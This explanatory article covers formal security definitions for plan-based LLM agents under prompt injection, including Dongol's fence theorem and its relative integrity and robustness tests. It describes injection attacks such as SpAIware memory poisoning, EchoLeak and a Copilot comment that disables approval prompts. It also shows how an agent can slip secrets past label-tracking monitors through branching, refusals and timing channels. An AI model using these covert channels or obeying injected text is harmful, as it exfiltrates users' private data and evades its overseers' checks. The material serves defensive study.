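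### How much a choice of action reveals

An agent can leak a secret through tool calls that do not contain it. If the stranger can see which of *k* permitted actions the agent takes, each choice carries up to log₂ *k* bits, and *n* choices carry up to

*n* · log₂ *k* bits.

A choice among 8 actions carries up to 3 bits, so 20 such choices carry up to 60, enough to pick out one of about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ possible messages. Sending a 128-bit encryption key takes 43 such choices, or 128 yes-or-no answers.

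Timing adds to the total. If the stranger can also tell in which second of a minute each action happens, each action is one of 8 × 60 = 480 distinguishable choices. One action then carries up to 8.9 bits, and 20 actions carry up to 178 bits.

These figures are upper limits because they assume that the stranger sees every action and that the model encodes the secret without mistakes. A developer can lower the limit by allowing fewer observable actions, but whether that is enough depends on the secret. Five actions, each chosen from eight options, carry at most 15 bits. That is enough to reveal a four-digit PIN, which contains only 13.3 bits, but it leaves 2¹¹³ candidates for a 128-bit key.

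### Three definitions of a leak

Dongol's paper on prompt injection, introduced earlier for its worst-case view of the quarantined model, compares several definitions of secrecy on the same small agents. In Priya's version, she tells the assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. Three things might then go wrong:

- The stranger does not request a meeting, but his email contains an instruction to send the calendar, and the assistant sends it.
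- The email contains an instruction to include a password reset code, which the assistant has from another task.
- The assistant's plan is different and sends the stranger only a "1" or a "0". His email makes the choice depend on Priya's private notes.

For any run τ, let Sec(τ) be the secrets the agent reads, Act(τ) the content the attacker supplies and Obs(τ) what the attacker observes. Two runs τ₁ and τ₂ form a leak if

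Act(τ₁) = Act(τ₂) and Obs(τ₁) ≠ Obs(τ₂).

In other words, the stranger sends the same email both times, but what he gets back depends on Priya's data.

**Noninterference** forbids all leaks. This is too strict for the agent even when nobody is attacking it, because its replies to meeting requests depend on Priya's calendar.

A system has **explicit secrecy** if no secret reaches its output by copying or calculation. The agent's choice of action may still reveal secrets. Costa and colleagues show that tracking labels at run time, combined with a monitor, can enforce explicit secrecy and safety properties. They consider this enough to stop most practical injections.

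**Relative security** compares the deployed agent with a reference agent. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted text. For every leak (τ₁, τ₂) of the deployed agent, there must be a leak (ρ₁, ρ₂) of the reference agent with

Sec(ρ₁) = Sec(τ₁) and Sec(ρ₂) = Sec(τ₂).

The reference agent starts with the same memory, but the attacker may send it a different email. An injection therefore counts as a leak only if it lets the attacker distinguish secrets that no email could have distinguished through the plan itself. The idea comes from research on processors that run instructions before it is clear whether the program needs them. Running instructions early can expose secrets that the program would otherwise protect.

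| What the stranger receives | Noninterference | Explicit secrecy | Relative security |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calendar | Leak | Leak | No leak |
| The reset code | Leak | Leak | Leak |
| A "1" or "0" that depends on the notes | Leak | No leak | Leak |

Sending the calendar to the stranger satisfies relative security because the stranger could have obtained it by requesting a meeting. But the assistant still disobeyed Priya, who did not authorise a reply to this email.

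With relative security, nobody has to list the permitted disclosures for each task, because the plan serves as the list. But the definition can be too permissive. Suppose the plan lets a stranger guess Priya's PIN and tells him whether he is right, and an injection makes the assistant send the whole PIN. Without the injection, the stranger might have needed thousands of guesses, but this still counts as relatively secure because, for any two PINs, some guess would have told them apart. Dongol also defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, in which the reference agent's input can't depend on the secret, so sending the PIN is a leak.

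The comparison can also give odd results when a developer removes a tool. If the plan already emails a secret to the stranger, an injection that reveals the same secret through a web address discloses nothing new, so it does not count as a leak. Once the developer removes the mail tool, the plan no longer discloses the secret, and the same web request becomes a leak.

### A leak that labels miss

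The "1" or "0" gets past a system whose labels follow data but not branching. Simplified, the plan is:

```
notes  = read_notes()                         # private
email  = read_email()
answer = quarantined("Should the reply be 1?", email, notes)
if answer == "yes": send_email("stranger", "1")
else:               send_email("stranger", "0")
```

1. The quarantined model receives private notes, so its answer is private.
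2. The program uses the answer to choose a branch, but does not put it in the message.
3. The text "1" or "0" is a constant in the plan, so its label is public.
4. The monitor checks that label and permits the message.

If the stranger's text makes the model answer "yes" only when the notes mention a new job, he learns whether they do. Asking 128 different questions this way would reveal a 128-bit key, even though every message passes the check.

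The remedy is to add the condition's label to everything in the branches, as SPA does. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to do this, but Dongol models only its normal mode.

Refusals can also reveal information. Suppose the gateway permits web requests only to one newsletter's site. An injection makes the assistant request that site if a secret is 0 and the stranger's site otherwise. The gateway refuses the request to the stranger's site, but anyone who can see whether the newsletter's server received a request learns whether the secret is 0. An error message that names a refused tool can also reveal which permissions Priya has granted.

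### The fence theorem

Dongol's framework, PlanTERS, published in November 2026, is a formal model of agents that fix a plan before they read untrusted data. It includes proofs or disproofs of relative security for 25 small example agents. Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every logical step, verified about 31,600 lines of definitions and proofs.

The proofs do not depend on how well the model resists injections. They assume that the attacker chooses which text the model treats as an instruction, which tool call it makes in response and when, and that the call's arguments can include anything in the agent's memory. Under these assumptions, marking untrusted text and telling the model not to obey it provides no protection, because a worst-case model obeys it anyway.

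The main result concerns a fence, which is a rule that withdraws tools when the agent reads untrusted data:

*If the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection could call, no later than the first untrusted read, and never gives any of them back, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan.*

The theorem has further conditions:

- Each injection causes a single tool call, and the agent does not store the result. An injection that could overwrite the plan's variables might put a secret into a message that the plan sends anyway.
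- The times at which the model obeys an injection follow a schedule fixed in advance. They don't depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of messages, but not their timing. The proof compares only runs in which the same number of messages reaches the attacker between reads, so it does not rule out a leak through the number of messages.
- The attacker cannot see refusals.
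- The run ends. For an agent that may run forever, the model must not go on obeying injections forever.

The proof runs the deployed agent and the reference agent side by side. Both take the same steps until the deployed agent's model follows an injected instruction. By then the agent has read untrusted data, so the fence is already up. The monitor refuses the call, with no visible effect and no change to the monitor's state. The reference agent waits during that step, and then both continue as before. The stranger therefore observes the same messages from both agents.

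The fence is a safety property, much like Schneider's rule about file reads, so a monitor can enforce it. Like that rule, it can also block legitimate messages. Priya's assistant has to read the stranger's email before it can send Daniel a summary, so a fence that withdraws `send_email` also blocks the summary. The developer could give the assistant a separate outbox for Daniel and withdraw everything else. The theorem would then cover injections that use the withdrawn tools, but not one that sends Daniel something extra.

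Dongol applied the theorem to a reported attack on an agent connected to GitHub. An outsider's problem report led the agent to publish private data in a pull request, a proposed change to a public project. Withdrawing the pull request tool when the agent reads the report prevents the leak. But the user had asked the agent to deal with such reports, and doing so might require a pull request.

An assistant that works all day eventually needs its tools back. If the fence returns them while the stranger's email is still in the conversation, the model can use them to follow the email's instructions. PlanTERS therefore includes a version of the fence that returns tools only at the start of a new session, when the model retains nothing from earlier untrusted text.

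Long-term memory can break that condition. In an attack on ChatGPT called SpAIware, a web page or document caused the model to save an instruction to its memory, and ChatGPT loaded that memory into every later conversation. The instruction made ChatGPT show images whose web addresses contained the user's messages. To prevent this, the fence has to treat loading the memory as another untrusted read.

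### Where the fence has to go

In another set of examples, the plan raises the fence itself by calling a function named `lock`, which withdraws the mail tool for the rest of the run. Suppose the assistant has to read the stranger's email and Priya's account number. Three orders are possible:

| Fence | Order of steps | When an injection can send mail | What it can disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | Email, account number, `lock` | From reading the email until `lock` | The account number and anything already in memory |
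| Middle | Email, `lock`, account number | From reading the email until `lock` | Anything already in memory |
| Early | `lock`, email, account number | Never | Nothing through the mail tool |

The middle position may be unsafe even though the assistant does not yet have the account number. The assistant may have other private data from an earlier session, which the model can send as soon as it has read the email.

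On a processor, a developer can often put the barrier just before the existing code that would leak. That doesn't work against an injection, because the injected text adds a new leaking call, which the model can make at any point after reading the text.

Checking tools one at a time doesn't work either. In Dongol's examples, an agent that can only read the inbox does not leak, and neither does one that can only fetch web pages, but an agent with both tools can be made to leak.

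### Approving a tool or an exact call

Unlike a fence, approval lets the assistant use a tool after it has read untrusted text. If Priya reads a draft reply to the stranger and approves it, much depends on what her approval permits.

If it permits the next use of the mail tool, the attack goes as follows:

1. The assistant reads the stranger's email, which contains an instruction to send Priya's private notes.
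2. Priya approves the harmless draft.
3. Before the plan sends the draft, the model obeys the email and sends the notes.
4. The approval is now used up, so the monitor refuses Priya's own reply.

If the approval covers the exact recipient and text, the monitor blocks the notes at step 3 and the draft goes out as planned. Dongol proves that this holds whatever mail an injection tries to send, provided the model eventually stops obeying it. The stranger receives every reply Priya approved and nothing else.

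Even exact approval leaves a small timing channel. If the notes contain exactly the same text as the approved draft, the injected call matches the approval and the reply goes out one step early. A stranger who can measure the timing learns that the two texts are the same. The attack needs an unlikely coincidence, but it shows why a proof has to specify what the attacker can observe.

A limit on the number of messages is less precise than either kind of approval. If the assistant may send only one message, an injection can cause it to send an injected message before the planned one. The limit prevents this only if the assistant sends the planned message before reading untrusted data.

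### Harmful acts that leak nothing

Relative security concerns disclosure, so it does not detect an injection that makes the assistant pay the stranger. The payment reveals nothing about Priya that the stranger did not already know.

Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, extends the comparison to actions. An agent has relative integrity if any sequence of actions that an attacker can cause is one that some attacker could also have caused in the reference agent, given the same trusted inputs. Suppose Priya asks the assistant to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. The results depend on what the invoice contains:

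- If it contains an instruction to pay Mallory instead of Bob, the payment passes. An ordinary invoice with Mallory's name in the payee field would have had the same effect.
- If it contains an instruction to pay Mallory as well, the agent fails, because the reference agent never pays twice.
- If it contains an instruction to delete Bob's email afterwards, the agent fails, because the reference agent never deletes anything in this task.

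The payment to Mallory passes because the plan takes the payee from the invoice. Preventing it requires a better plan or a separate rule about who may receive money.

Dongol's models of three published attacks show that disclosure and unauthorised action are separate problems:

| Attack | Discloses more than the plan would | Acts in a way the plan could not |
|---|---|---|
| A bill in AgentDojo makes the agent pay the attacker as well | No | Yes |
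| EchoLeak: an email makes Microsoft 365 Copilot put the user's data in the web address of an image | Yes | No, because its answers can contain images anyway |
| A comment in a source file makes GitHub Copilot turn off its approval prompts and run a command | No | Yes |

The fence theorem also holds for relative integrity, but withdrawing the payment tool prevents payment of the legitimate bill too. Restricting payments to a list of known suppliers blocks payments to strangers and still allows the bill to be paid. An injection could still cause a second payment to a listed supplier, unless the gateway also limits the amount.

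An agent can pass both tests and still be unsafe if the reference agent could disclose the same secret in one run and perform the same action in another, but never both in the same run. Dongol illustrates this with Tensor Trust, a game in which players protect an account with a secret access code and a language model decides whether a visitor has supplied it. In recorded games, the input "[correct password]" opened 43 accounts protected by 36 different codes. Dongol selected these accounts because the input worked on them, so the count does not give a success rate.

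In the analysis, each account protects an imaginary private record. A visitor with the right code could obtain any one of these records, so releasing one is not an unauthorised action. A visitor who guesses wrong learns something about the code, so the disclosure test finds no new leak either. But no honest input opens two accounts with different codes. Dongol's combined test, relative robustness, detects this because the reference agent must reproduce the disclosure and the action in the same runs. The fix is to compare the code in ordinary software and leave the model out of the decision.

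### What the proofs leave out

PlanTERS covers one agent at a time, not several agents that combine what they know, as OpenAI's agents did in July. It also excludes side channels and planners that misunderstand the user. The fence theorem can cover a malicious tool description that the agent reads as untrusted text, but not one that misleads the planner. If the planner addresses Priya's summary to the wrong Daniel, the reference agent follows the same faulty plan, so comparing the two agents does not reveal the error.

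The model also doesn't cover tools whose answers depend on the request. If the stranger runs a search engine, for example, he sees the query before he chooses the results, and the query may contain Priya's data.

The largest exclusion is the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each call as it goes. Such an agent has no plan fixed in advance, so there is no reference agent to compare it with. Priya's original assistant works this way.

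Even for an agent with a fixed plan, the theorems describe a small formal language. For seL4, further proofs connect the specification to the kernel's code. With PlanTERS, the developer of a real agent has to establish seven assumptions, including these:

- The model can reach tools and untrusted data only through the monitor, which decides one request at a time. A program that runs several tool calls in parallel must still put them in order for the monitor.
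- Untrusted text enters the conversation only after the monitor has permitted the read.
- Showing Priya an answer has no effect that the stranger can observe. This fails if her mail program loads an image from his server.
- The stranger cannot write to any source that the plan trusts. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders does not qualify.

A mistake in any of these can cause a leak even if the proof is correct. The formal definitions also have to match what the paper claims in words. Claude Code helped write the theorems and proofs in Isabelle. Isabelle can confirm that a proof is valid, but people had to check that each theorem was the intended one.

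### Refusing everything

A monitor that refuses every tool call satisfies relative security. The reference agent runs under the same monitor, so neither sends anything and there is nothing to compare. Schneider's framework has the same limiting case, because a rule that forbids every run never permits a violation.

A less extreme version can be hard to notice. In one of Dongol's examples, a quarantined model drafts a reply from an email and the user's private notes. The label check treats every reply drafted this way as private and refuses to send it, even when the reply contains nothing from the notes. The agent is provably secure whatever the quarantined model writes, but it never answers an email, so a developer has to test separately whether the agent can still do its job.
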